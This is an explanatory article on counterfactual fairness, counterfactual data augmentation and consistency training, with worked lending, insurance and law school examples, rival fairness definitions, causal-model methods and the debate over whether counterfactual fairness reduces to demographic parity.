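# Counterfactual fairness, counterfactual data augmentation and consistency training as ways to impose equal treatment on a model

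## Equal treatment as a requirement added to training

Counterfactual fairness, counterfactual data augmentation and consistency training are methods for making a machine-learning model treat inputs the same when they differ only in something that should not matter, such as an applicant's race. Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction about a person would have been the same had their race been different. It relies on a causal model, a set of equations that derive each fact about a person from its causes. In counterfactual data augmentation, developers add altered copies of the training examples, such as ones with "he" changed to "she", and usually keep the original label. In consistency training, they alter a prompt in a way that should make no difference and train the model to behave as it does on the original.

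Each of these methods adds a requirement to ordinary training, in which a developer picks a training objective and adjusts the model until it stops improving on that objective. The objective is the quantity that training optimises, such as prediction error or a reward score. Equal treatment usually has to be added as an external constraint, meaning a requirement that the objective does not contain.

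### Why lower error can mean unequal treatment

Suppose a lender has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups. 80 people in group 1 repaid their loans, as did 60 in group 0. The lender knows nothing else about them. It trains a model to give each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default).

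If the model must give everyone the same score, the best choice is 0.7, and the average error is 0.21. If it can use group membership, the best scores are 0.8 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 0, and the error falls to 0.20, so training produces the unequal scores. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.7, all of group 1 gets a loan and nobody in group 0 does, including the 60 in every hundred who would have repaid. This can happen without anyone intending it. If both groups had repaid at a rate of 70%, using group membership would not have lowered the error, and the same procedure would have scored everyone alike, but only because the repayment rates happened to match.

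Deleting the group column does not help much if another column predicts group membership. Suppose 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 live in the north of the city, and district has no effect of its own on repayment. A model given only the district will score northerners 0.78 and southerners 0.62, with an error of about 0.204. This recovers nearly two thirds of the accuracy gained from using group membership. The average score is 0.764 in group 1 and 0.636 in group 0, so the gap shrinks only from 0.2 to about 0.13.

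Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that under reasonable conditions a model trained without constraints comes close to calibration within groups, which means that among people with a given score, the same share repay whichever group they belong to. The closer the model gets to the best achievable error, the closer it gets to calibration, and the more strongly it violates two other standard fairness criteria, one of which is that scores be independent of group. The lender's first model fits this result, since a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of repayment, but the scores depend only on group. Any fairness requirement beyond calibration has to be imposed, and in this example giving everyone the same score raises the error by 0.01.

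### Which cases are alike

The oldest answer to what the lender should impose is that like cases should be treated alike. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones, and he defined a just distribution as one in which shares are proportional to merit. He noted that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but that supporters of democracy take merit to be free status, supporters of oligarchy take it to be wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy take it to be excellence. The principle is compatible with all three views. It was also compatible with slavery, since anyone who held that slaves were inferior by nature could treat them as unlike cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) therefore notes that the principle lent little support to criticism of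 social hierarchy.

The law professor Peter Westen, in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), turned this looseness into an argument for giving up the language of equality. Burton (1982) lays out the argument in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*. If "alike" means alike in every respect, the principle applies to nobody, since no two people are identical. If it means alike in at least one respect, the principle requires the same treatment for everyone, since any two people have something in common. Both readings are absurd, so "alike" must mean alike in the respects that morally matter. Inspecting two people won't reveal which respects those are, so someone has to adopt a standard. But once a standard specifies who should get what, applying it correctly already gives the same treatment to everyone it covers in the same way, so the instruction to treat likes alike adds nothing.

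The objection is hard to answer in the lender's case. Two applicants could count as alike if they have the same income, the same income and district, or the same income relative to what people of their background usually earn. Each standard produces a different lending policy, and each policy treats like cases alike by its own standard.

Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, replied to a later book in which Westen made the same case. He granted that the slogan settles little, but argued that a deeper idea of equality, equal concern for everyone's interests, helps to choose the standard. His example was the distribution of gas masks in Israel during Iraqi missile attacks. As Waldron described it, the government issued masks to citizens but not to residents of the occupied territories, because it said there were not enough. Officials can apply a "citizens first" rule with perfect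 consistency, so the slogan does not exclude it. Waldron compared it with two other rules. Giving masks first to rescue workers also benefits people without masks, who become more likely to get help in an attack. Giving them first to people without a sealed room might reduce those people's risk of harm from 50% to about the 10% that everyone else faces. Both of these rules can be justified by the interests of everyone under the government's control, while "citizens first" cannot be justified to non-citizens in this way.

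This is a good reply because it shows that a commitment to equality can eliminate some standards, which an empty idea could not do. But it does not determine which standard to use, and Waldron found no ready answer to the choice between rescue workers and the most vulnerable. Chemerinsky, another of Westen's critics, thought it obvious that equality by itself is insufficient (*In Defense of Equality*, 1983). That concession matters most to anyone training a model, because optimisation cannot produce the lists that these methods need. Counterfactual fairness needs a list of protected attributes, the features of a person that should not affect how they are treated. Data augmentation needs a list of words to swap, and consistency training needs a list of harmless alterations.

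### Four definitions of fairness

Computer scientists have turned several rival standards into formulas. In these formulas, A is the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, Y the true outcome, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") the model's prediction or decision. The lender that sees only the district can serve as a test case. With a cut-off of 0.7, it approves northerners and refuses southerners, so it approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0.

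**Fairness through unawareness** requires only that the decision make no explicit use of the protected attribute:

Ŷ = f(X), with A left out.

The district lender satisfies the definition, which is weak because other features can carry the same information as the one the developer removed.

**Individual fairness** comes from Dwork and colleagues, who set it out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They imagine a model M that assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and require that for any two people x and y

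D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, and D measures how different their probabilities are. The model breaks the rule if two applicants are 0.1 apart and it approves one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7. A model that treats everyone the same satisfies the rule trivially, so the developer looks for the most accurate model among those that comply. The formula does not define d, which is equivalent to Westen's missing standard. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) observes that the people who set the policy must define it.

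**Demographic parity** compares groups instead of individuals:

P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1).

The requirement is that predictions have the same distribution in every group. The district lender fails it by a wide margin, 10% against 90%. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) point out in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* that this requirement rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome differs between groups, even if the difference is unobjectionable.

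**Equality of opportunity** avoids that result by looking only at people who turn out to have the good outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

The district lender approves 72 of the 80 people in group 1 who would repay, but only 6 of the 60 in group 0. It fails this test too, although a perfect predictor would pass. The formula does not account for bias in Y. If Y records arrests, and police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, the comparison uses the arrest records without correcting for this.

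A developer cannot avoid choosing between fairness criteria by imposing them all. Tang and colleagues recount a result that two groups of researchers reached independently: except in special cases, no two of three criteria can hold together. The three are demographic parity, calibration (here meaning that positive and negative predictions are equally reliable across groups) and a stricter version of equality of opportunity that also equalises false approvals. Unconstrained training already tends towards calibration, so imposing criteria that conflict with it will reduce accuracy.

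### Causal models and the three-step counterfactual

None of these formulas takes into account why the groups differ. For the district lender, demographic parity compares approval rates of 10% and 90%, and those rates would be the same whether group membership had led people to live in the north or had nothing to do with where they lived. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) argued that these reasons should matter and used causal inference to represent them.

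A causal model consists of observable variables, background factors and equations. The observable variables are things like a person's race, district or income. The background factors, written U, affect the observable variables but are not directly recorded or caused by anything in the model. Each observable variable has an equation that computes its value from its causes. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, and a variable's descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following the arrows. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone, much as an experimenter might assign a treatment by lottery. It can change only that variable and its descendants.

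Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also tend to like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can see the colour of the car and cannot see aggression. Put crudely in numbers, let A be 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, let U be aggression, and let X be a score for how strongly the driver prefers red:

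X = A + U.

For a driver with A = 1 and X = 3, calculating what X would have been had A been 0 takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the background factor from what is known about this driver. Since 3 = 1 + U, U must be 2.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and leave the equation for X as it was.
3. Recompute. With A = 0 and U = 2, X comes out as 2.

The driver has the same temperament, and only the liking for red has changed. If the insurer charges 100 times X, the premium is 300 in the real world and 200 in the counterfactual one, so the driver pays 100 extra because of race, although the insurer never recorded it. If it charges 100 times (X − A), the premium is 200 in both. The second formula is the fair one in this model, even though it uses race. Kusner and colleagues make the general point that, in a linear model of this kind, a standard regression on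 both race and car colour amounts to predicting from aggression alone, and leaving race out may introduce unfairness. Counterfactual fairness requires predictions to stay the same under this sort of change.

This differs from simply changing A in the record and keeping X at 3, which would describe a different driver. Someone with A = 0 and X = 3 must have U = 3, and is therefore more aggressive than the driver in the example. Comparing the two would match drivers who like the same cars but differ in aggressiveness.

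This example has a single solution because it has one equation and one unknown. Usually the evidence doesn't fully determine the background factors. Suppose there were two of them and the equation were X = (A × U₁) + U₂. For the same driver, the first step would show only that U₁ and U₂ add up to 3, and would yield a range of possible pairs with a probability for each. With A set to 0, X equals U₂, so the last step would give a distribution for X instead of a single value. A more serious problem is that the result depends on the equation chosen. Had the modeller written X = 2A + U, the same driver would have had U = 1, and the counterfactual X would have been 1. Kusner and colleagues concede that specifying the equations is a strong assumption. Someone using a causal model must still decide which differences matter, and must also know where they come from.

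### Where a constraint can act

Once the lender has settled on a standard, it still has to build it into the model. Tang and colleagues sort the techniques by whether they operate before training, during it, or afterwards on the finished model's outputs, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. Adjusting outputs does not change training. A constraint that enters training can act in at least five places.

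The simplest place to impose equal treatment is the model's inputs. The lender can withhold group membership, or both group membership and district. If it has a causal model, it can withhold whatever the protected attribute has influenced and use estimates of the background factors as inputs.

The lender can also change the training data. Suppose it copies every record, switches the group in the copy and keeps the repayment outcome. Each group in the enlarged file now repays at a rate of 70%, so group membership no longer predicts repayment. But if the copies keep their original district, the district still predicts it. Altering records without changing such proxies achieves no more than unawareness. A model that sees both features will score northerners 0.78 and southerners 0.62, exactly as if the lender had only deleted the group column.

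A third place is the loss, the number that training minimises. Here the lender adds a term for unequal treatment to the term for error and chooses a weight, usually written λ (lambda), for how much it counts:

loss = prediction error + λ × (score for group 1 − score for group 0)².

In the original example, where the model sees only group membership, λ = 0 gives the unconstrained scores of 0.8 and 0.6. With λ = 1, the best scores are 0.72 and 0.68, and the error rises from 0.20 to 0.2064. Larger values of λ push both scores towards 0.7 and the error towards 0.21. No finite λ closes the gap completely, so the penalty discourages unequal scores without forbidding them. Other penalties compare the model's outputs on two versions of the same input rather than group averages.

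Developers of language models can impose equal treatment through the reward used in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences. Developers can reduce the reward when two prompts that differ only in, say, the race of the person asking get answers of different quality. They can also adjust the reward model so that it gives the same answer the same score for both people.

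Finally, a constraint can apply to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Training can push the activations for two versions of a prompt closer together, or make it hard to infer a person's group from them. This is more demanding than constraining only the outputs. If all the activations at some layer are identical for two inputs, and the rest of the computation depends on nothing else, the outputs must be identical too. But identical outputs don't guarantee identical activations, because a model can compute the same answer in different ways, and those differences may lead to different answers on another question.

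## Predicting law school grades with a causal model

A law school can train a model on past students' records to predict applicants' first-year grades. If race affected those students' schooling, it probably also affected their undergraduate grades, entrance exam scores and law school grades. A model trained only for accuracy will carry those effects into its predictions. Kusner and colleagues used this problem to test counterfactual fairness. They trained the predictor to minimize ordinary prediction error, but restricted its inputs to quantities that, according to a causal model, race and sex had not influenced.

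### The definition and a way to satisfy it

Take a person with protected attribute a and other recorded features x. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair to that person if

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take.

The terms after each vertical bar are what the school knows about the applicant. They include the applicant's real attribute, even on the side where the attribute is changed, because the real attribute helps to infer the background factors U. The arrow marks an intervention that sets the attribute to a′ on the right and to its real value on the left, so the left side describes the actual world. The school cannot observe U, so the causal model assigns a probability to each possible value of U, and P is the total probability of the values that lead to the prediction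 y.

The definition applies to each person separately. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule requiring only that the average prediction stay the same when everyone's race is switched would allow strong discrimination against half the population if the other half gained as much. The definition sets no standard of accuracy, so a school that predicts the same grade for everybody satisfies it. It also takes the list of protected attributes as given, though Kusner and colleagues advise adding any causes of those attributes that the model includes, such as the mother's race as a cause of the applicant's race. Philosophers dispute whether race can be a cause, and Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes. A variant of the definition exempts some causal paths.

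They also prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not descendants of A, which makes the definition usable. The background factors qualify because nothing in the model causes them.

The three steps of the counterfactual for one applicant show why this holds for any such variable W. Abduction uses the same evidence on both sides of the equation, so it gives the same probabilities for the background factors. Action changes only the equation for A, so W could differ at the prediction step only if a chain of arrows led from A to W, but then W would be a descendant of A. So for any given values of the background factors, W has the same value under a and a′. The same is true of any function of such variables, so the distribution of the prediction stays the same.

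The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A predictor may use descendants of A if the influence of A cancels out, as it does in the car insurer's premium of 100 × (X − A).

### What happens when the insurer deletes race

The insurer does not need to know about that cancellation in advance. Suppose a driver's expected claims are Y = 100U, where U is aggression, and the driver's preference for red cars is X = A + U, as before. Half of all drivers belong to the race in question, so A has a variance of 0.25. U has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to race.

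If the insurer deletes race and fits a least-squares line to X alone, the slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, or 100 / 1.25 = 80, so each extra point of liking for red adds 80 to the premium. Belonging to the race adds one point to X without adding any aggression, so every member pays 80 more than they otherwise would.

If the insurer fits the line to both X and A, the premium is 100X − 100A, which equals 100U. In this example, deleting race also raises the typical error from zero to about 45.

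This works because race has no effect on accidents. Suppose instead that discrimination had raised the recorded claims of one race, so that Y = 100U + 20A. A regression on both features would then reproduce this formula and charge people for the discrimination. Kusner and colleagues assume that race likewise affects the law school grades that the school wants to predict. The school therefore has to estimate the background factors and base its predictions on those, rather than just add race to an ordinary regression.

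### The algorithm and its three levels

The algorithm, which Kusner and colleagues call FairLearning, needs a causal model and a set of past records.

1. For each past student, compute the probabilities of the background factors given the student's features and protected attributes, and draw several samples from them.
2. Replace the student's record with several copies, each carrying one of the sampled values.
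3. Train a predictor on the copies by minimising ordinary prediction error, giving it only the sampled background factors and any recorded features that are not descendants of A.

For a new applicant, the school repeats the first step and averages the predictions over the samples. It still needs the applicant's race because the causal model uses race to infer the background factors, but race is not a direct input to the predictor.

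The algorithm can run on three levels of assumptions, and stronger assumptions let the predictor extract more information from the same records. At Level 1, the developer uses only recorded features that are not descendants of the protected attribute. This requires knowing roughly which variables come before which, but often leaves little to predict from. At Level 2, the developer postulates hidden causes of the recorded features, such as a student's knowledge, and infers them with some uncertainty. At Level 3, the developer writes equations that determine each feature exactly, usually as a function of its recorded causes plus an error term, and uses the error terms as inputs to the predictor.

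Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, show how much Level 1 can reduce accuracy. They predicted final mathematics grades for 395 pupils in Portuguese secondary schools, with gender as the protected attribute. A causal discovery algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns in the data, classed study time, absences and grades from earlier in the year as descendants of gender. Removing those features raised a linear model's error from 2.03 to 4.17, whereas removing only gender gave an error of 2.01.

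### The law school experiment

The data came from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. It recorded race, sex, undergraduate grade-point average (GPA), score on the entrance exam (LSAT) and average grade in the first year. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex had biased all three measures of performance, which left no recorded feature that Level 1 could use.

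For Level 2 they assumed a hidden variable, knowledge, that was independent of race and sex. In their model each student's GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade depend on knowledge, race and sex, with some randomness. They estimated the strength of each influence from the training records, inferred each student's knowledge, and predicted first-year grades from inferred knowledge alone.

For Level 3 they dropped the single hidden variable. They predicted GPA from race and sex, subtracted the prediction from the actual GPA, and did the same for the LSAT. The two residuals measure how far a student's GPA and LSAT score are above or below those predicted for someone of the same race and sex. They then used these residuals to predict first-year grades.

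They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest. The errors below are root mean squared errors (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades.

| Inputs to the predictor | RMSE |
|---|---|
| GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| GPA and LSAT only | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge (Level 2) | 0.929 |
| Residuals of GPA and LSAT (Level 3) | 0.918 |

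Counterfactual fairness raised the error by 6.4% with the knowledge variable and by 5.2% with residuals, compared with a model that used every feature. Deleting race and sex raised it by 2.4%, so the additional error from the causal method was fairly small.

To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the knowledge model was true. They used it to generate students first with their actual race and sex, then with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both the predictor that used everything and the one that used only GPA and LSAT, though the second shifted less. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted model had only a very weak link from sex to GPA and LSAT scores.

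This check shows that deleting race does not remove its influence if the knowledge model is correct, but it doesn't show that the model is correct. Kusner and colleagues defend it as standard practice in causal inference, where researchers test a method on data that satisfy its assumptions. That is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but a law school would also want to know whether the assumptions hold for its applicants. The accuracy figures, unlike this check, are based on real grades.

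Kim and Kim later obtained similar errors using 20,798 of the students. Their linear models had RMSEs of 0.85 with all features, 0.86 without race and sex, and 0.90 with the counterfactual method. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the RMSEs were 0.71, 0.77 and 0.75, so the counterfactual method predicted grades better than deleting race and sex did. The distances between the groups' predictions were 1.03, 0.47 and 0.13, but these measure demographic parity rather than counterfactual fairness.

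Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, reduced the loss of accuracy further by adjusting the outputs of a finished model. Their method groups students by estimated ability. Within each level of ability, it ranks each student's prediction within the student's racial group, then assigns the average of the groups' predictions at that rank. A student at the 70th percentile of one group gets the same final prediction as a student of the same estimated ability at the 70th percentile of the other. This preserves information that a predictor based only on ability discards. On Black and white students in the law school data, the ability-only predictor had 8.6% more error than the unconstrained model, while the new method had 5.4% more and removed about 99% of the measured unfairness.

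The result depended on how Generali Lince and colleagues estimated ability. When they replaced the knowledge model with a neural network that infers hidden variables, the extra error almost vanished, but 20% of the measured unfairness remained. In each case they measured unfairness among students with the same estimated ability, which does not test whether the estimate is good. They acknowledge that bias may persist if the estimate is poor or still contains some information about race.

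### Two applicants with the same grades

To see one consequence of the residual method, suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, both have a GPA of 3.2. The average GPA is 3.0 in Ana's group and 3.3 in Ben's, and the causal model attributes the whole difference to group membership.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average GPA in own group | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Own GPA | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Residual | +0.2 | −0.1 |
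| GPA if they had belonged to the other group | 3.5 | 2.9 |

If the school predicts a first-year grade of 3.0 plus half the residual, Ana gets 3.10 and Ben gets 2.95, even though their academic records are identical. The predictor is counterfactually fair because each prediction would have been the same if that person had belonged to the other group.

Using GPA alone would give Ana and Ben the same prediction, but it would not be counterfactually fair, because Ana would have had a 3.5 in Ben's group and received a higher prediction. The school must ignore group membership if it wants to give applicants with the same GPA the same prediction. To be counterfactually fair as well, it would have to give a GPA of 3.2 the same prediction as a GPA of 3.5, which is impossible if predictions rise with GPA.

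Kusner and colleagues see no contradiction in such cases because the two applicants have different background factors, like the drivers who shared a liking for red but differed in aggression. The causal model supplies the measure of similarity that individual fairness was missing, by counting applicants as alike if their residuals match. Whether this is fair to Ben depends on the causal model. If membership of Ana's group lowered her GPA by 0.3, the prediction corrects for a disadvantage that Ben did not face. If the groups' averages differ for some other reason, Ben gets a lower prediction to correct for a disadvantage that Ana never faced.

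### Why data cannot settle the equations

Kusner and colleagues admit that collecting more data will not, in general, show the school which causal model is right. They write that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

Ana's case shows how. Let A be 0 in her group and 1 in Ben's, let e be the residual, and suppose that residuals are spread evenly around zero in both groups. An additive model says

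GPA = 3.0 + 0.3A + e.

A mirror model matches the additive model for Ana's group but reverses the sign of the residual in Ben's, so that GPA = 3.3 − e there. Both models produce the same distribution of grades in each group. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups could not distinguish the models, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. But Ana's GPA in Ben's group would have been 3.5 under the additive model and 3.1 under the mirror model.

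Few people would believe the mirror model, since it implies that the best students in one group would have been the worst in the other, but no data contradict it. Other disagreements are harder to dismiss, such as whether to keep a student's luck fixed in the counterfactual. Part of Ana's +0.2 may be luck, such as a neighbour who happened to be quiet while she did her homework. If luck accounts for half the variation in residuals, the best guess is that only +0.1 reflects something lasting. Her counterfactual GPA is then 3.5 if her luck is kept fixed and 3.4 on average if it is drawn afresh. The residual method keeps it fixed, while Generali Lince and colleagues draw it afresh.

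Kusner and colleagues conclude that a causal model should count as a conjecture, open to revision if, for example, someone measures a previously hidden variable. A school using the model would still have to act on that conjecture. Most of the later work tries to reduce reliance on any single causal model.

### Using several models at once

In *When Worlds Collide* (2017), Russell, Kusner and colleagues proposed training a predictor to be approximately fair under several causal models. Requiring exact fairness under all of them is usually too restrictive. Ana must get the same prediction as a member of Ben's group with a 3.5 under the additive model, and as a member with a 3.1 under the mirror model. A predictor that satisfies both must therefore give the same prediction for a 3.5 and a 3.1 in Ben's group. Each further model adds more such equalities, until only constant predictions remain.

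They therefore allow a gap of up to ε (epsilon) between a person's prediction and the counterfactual one. Where a model gives only probabilities for the counterfactual, the gap must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ (delta). Training minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum over models of the average of max(0, gap − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, a gap of 0.08 counts as zero and a gap of 0.15 counts as 0.05. Russell and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the smallest that satisfied the requirement for 95% of people under every model. They rejected the simpler idea of averaging the fair predictors from different models, because the average could be very unfair to someone under one model, or even under all of them.

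In a test on the law school data that used the knowledge model and the residual model together, predictions became fairer and less accurate as ε decreased. The school needs the counterfactuals only during training and can later use the predictor without inferring anyone's hidden variables. But someone still has to list the candidate models, and the predictor is not guaranteed to be fair under a model that nobody listed. Both law school models, for example, assume that race directly affects GPA, LSAT scores and first-year grades.

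### Testing for hidden common causes

Causal models commonly leave out a factor that affects two recorded variables, a mistake statisticians call unmeasured confounding. For example, private tutoring might raise both GPA and LSAT scores. A model that omits tutoring may misjudge how much of a student's LSAT score comes from the same causes as their GPA, and so get the counterfactual scores wrong.

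Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to estimate how unfair a predictor could be if its causal model misses some confounding. They build a fair predictor from an assumed model in which the error terms for GPA and LSAT are uncorrelated. They then fit a second model in which the error terms have a chosen correlation, use it to generate a counterfactual version of each student, and measure how much the predictor's output changes. Repeating this for different correlations shows how much hidden confounding it would take to make the predictor unacceptably unfair. Experts can then judge whether that much is plausible.

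On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9. The fair predictor scored better at every correlation than ordinary predictors trained with or without race. That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the predictors differently. They measured how much the fair predictor's output changed between real and counterfactual students, but scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor's output on real students, which takes the guessed model as the standard. The fair predictor's own curve is the more useful result. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) offers a similar analysis for several causal definitions of fairness.

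### Working with an incomplete diagram

Another approach is to assume less about the diagram. Data can show which variables are related once others are held fixed, but often not the direction of every arrow. If A and C are related only through B, the arrows might run from A to B to C, from C to B to A, or from B to both. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) describes a method that looks for variables that are non-descendants of the protected attribute in every diagram that fits the data. By the lemma, predictions from those variables are fair whichever diagram is right. However, this is a Level 1 method, so it cannot help the law school if race affects everything in the record. The paper also leaves hidden common causes to future work.

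*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) requires even less detail. The user sorts the variables into clusters, such as medical results or educational background, and an algorithm learns only the arrows between clusters. Training then penalises the largest unfairness among the diagrams that remain possible. In exchange, the method gives up the guarantee for individuals and instead equalises the distribution of predictions across the population under an intervention on the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues criticised this kind of rule for letting gains and losses cancel out. The method also assumes no hidden common causes.

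Recent audits report how uncertain their conclusions are. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, by Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), the user supplies only restrictions on the causal diagram, such as that nothing in the data can cause race. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible diagrams, so they run a discovery algorithm on many resampled versions of the data, compute counterfactuals under each diagram it finds, and report the spread of the results. In a test with artificial data, when they assumed that the protected attribute came before the two other features, 58% of the people a classifier had rejected would have been accepted with a different value of the attribute. When they instead ruled out any arrow from the attribute to one of the features, the figure for the same classifier was 0.4%.

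In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) avoid choosing the form of the equations. For categorical data, their algorithm samples from all the equations and background factors that fit both the data and the diagram, and returns a range for the effect. They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some ranges were informative, but one range for age was 42 percentage points wide, too wide to support a conclusion.

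Their result for race still depends heavily on the causal diagram. The one they inferred had no causal path from race to the score, so COMPAS would have counted as counterfactually fair by race whatever scores it gave. They nevertheless attributed a gap of 23 to 28 percentage points in the chance of a high score to common causes of race and the score, and argued that this should count as unfair. Valério and colleagues used court records from the same Florida county to train three classifiers without race as an input, and their diagram allowed race to affect criminal history. Changing defendants from white to Black turned between 27% and 42% of the predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending. The two audits examined different models, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

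*CAFP* (2026) describes a method that avoids these problems by doing without a causal model. It computes each person's prediction twice, once with the recorded protected attribute and once with it switched, and averages the two. The method works with any finished model, but it leaves the other features unchanged, which is the mistake that the red car example warns against. Under the insurer's fair premium, 100 × (X − A), the driver with A = 1 and X = 3 would be charged 200 as recorded and 300 with race switched, for an average of 250. Had the same driver not belonged to that race, X would have been 2, and the two premiums would have been 200 and 100, for an average of 150. The original formula gives 200 in both cases, so averaging adds a difference of 100 that is due to race.

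## Whether the causal model adds anything to equal group distributions

To make counterfactually fair predictions, the law school had to adopt equations that no data can confirm. To check demographic parity, it only has to compare the distributions of its predictions across groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two requirements are nearly equivalent, which would mean the causal model adds very little for the work it takes. Some later work treats this as settled, such as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which cites the result as an equivalence and on that basis finds the same faults in both definitions. But Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and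 Other Observations* that neither requirement implies the other in general.

### Two short proofs

Both proofs rely on the assumption that the background factors U, such as the law student's knowledge, are independent of the protected attribute A, so every group contains the same mix of them. Rosenblatt and Witter point out that the usual causal diagrams have no arrows into U or A.

One theorem is that counterfactual fairness guarantees demographic parity. For an applicant in group a with record x, fairness means that the prediction has the same distribution whether the school sets the attribute to a or to a′. Averaging over all the records in group a gives

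P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | A = a).

The left side is the actual distribution of predictions in group a. U has the same distribution in both groups, so replacing the condition A = a with A = a′ on the right side doesn't change its value. The right side is therefore the actual distribution in group a′, and predictions have the same distribution in both groups.

The converse theorem is that any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. To do this, we treat each applicant's prediction as their background factor, u, and define a new predictor that returns u. Parity ensures that u has the same distribution in every group, as the premise requires. The new predictor depends only on u, so switching an applicant's group does not change their prediction.

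The new predictor gives each person the same score as the old one did, so this proof changes only the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with parity need not be counterfactually fair if the causal model is specified first. Their theorem applies when the developer is free to choose the causal model afterwards.

### Six predictors on the law school data

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six ways of predicting first-year grades, using four groups that combined race and sex. Three of the methods are named after Kusner and colleagues' three levels of assumption, but the one called "Level 1" only deletes race and sex, which is fairness through unawareness. Silva objects that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace this approach.

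The fourth method is a linear model that uses every feature. The last two rescale that model's predictions. One calculates how many standard deviations a student's prediction is above or below their group's average, then moves the prediction to the same position relative to the whole population. The other does the same with percentile ranks.

The parity test ranked all the predictions and checked whether the typical rank differed between groups. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups' predictions had the same distribution.

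| Method | RMSE | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with every feature | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Race and sex deleted ("Level 1") | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Inferred knowledge (Level 2) | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Residuals (Level 3) | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Rescaled by standard deviations | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Rescaled by rank | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The knowledge model passed the parity test, as the first theorem predicts, but had the largest error. Both rescaled models also passed, with less error and far less computation. Rosenblatt and Witter write that these two simple methods beat all three levels on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. The claim about accuracy is not quite right on this data, because the residual method had a smaller error than either rescaled model, though it failed the parity test.

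That failure is consistent with the theorem. Subtracting a regression prediction removes the average effects of race and sex, but the residuals still depend on race and sex if their distributions differ between groups in spread or shape. Rosenblatt and Witter found strong evidence of such dependence in the LSAT residuals. In Silva's view, such a result shows that the causal model is misspecified and is not evidence against the definition.

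Rosenblatt and Witter then compared how the models ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men. The rescaled models kept the order of the full linear model, as they must by construction. The three "levels" ranked the men very differently, both from the linear model and from one another. They consider this reordering a defect because, in their view, someone who does better than another member of the same group under unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone.

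Silva thinks the scrambled order is to be expected when predictors use different information and grades are hard to predict. He compared students' rescaled predictions with their rescaled actual grades, this time without any causal method, and the two orders agreed only weakly. If the linear model ranks students so poorly, there is little reason to preserve its ranking.

The result also raises a problem for the claim of equivalence. The knowledge model and the rescaled models all passed the parity test, yet they gave the highest predictions to different Black men. Parity doesn't determine which men should get the highest predictions, but counterfactual fairness restricts the choice by requiring each man's prediction to match the one he would have received in another group.

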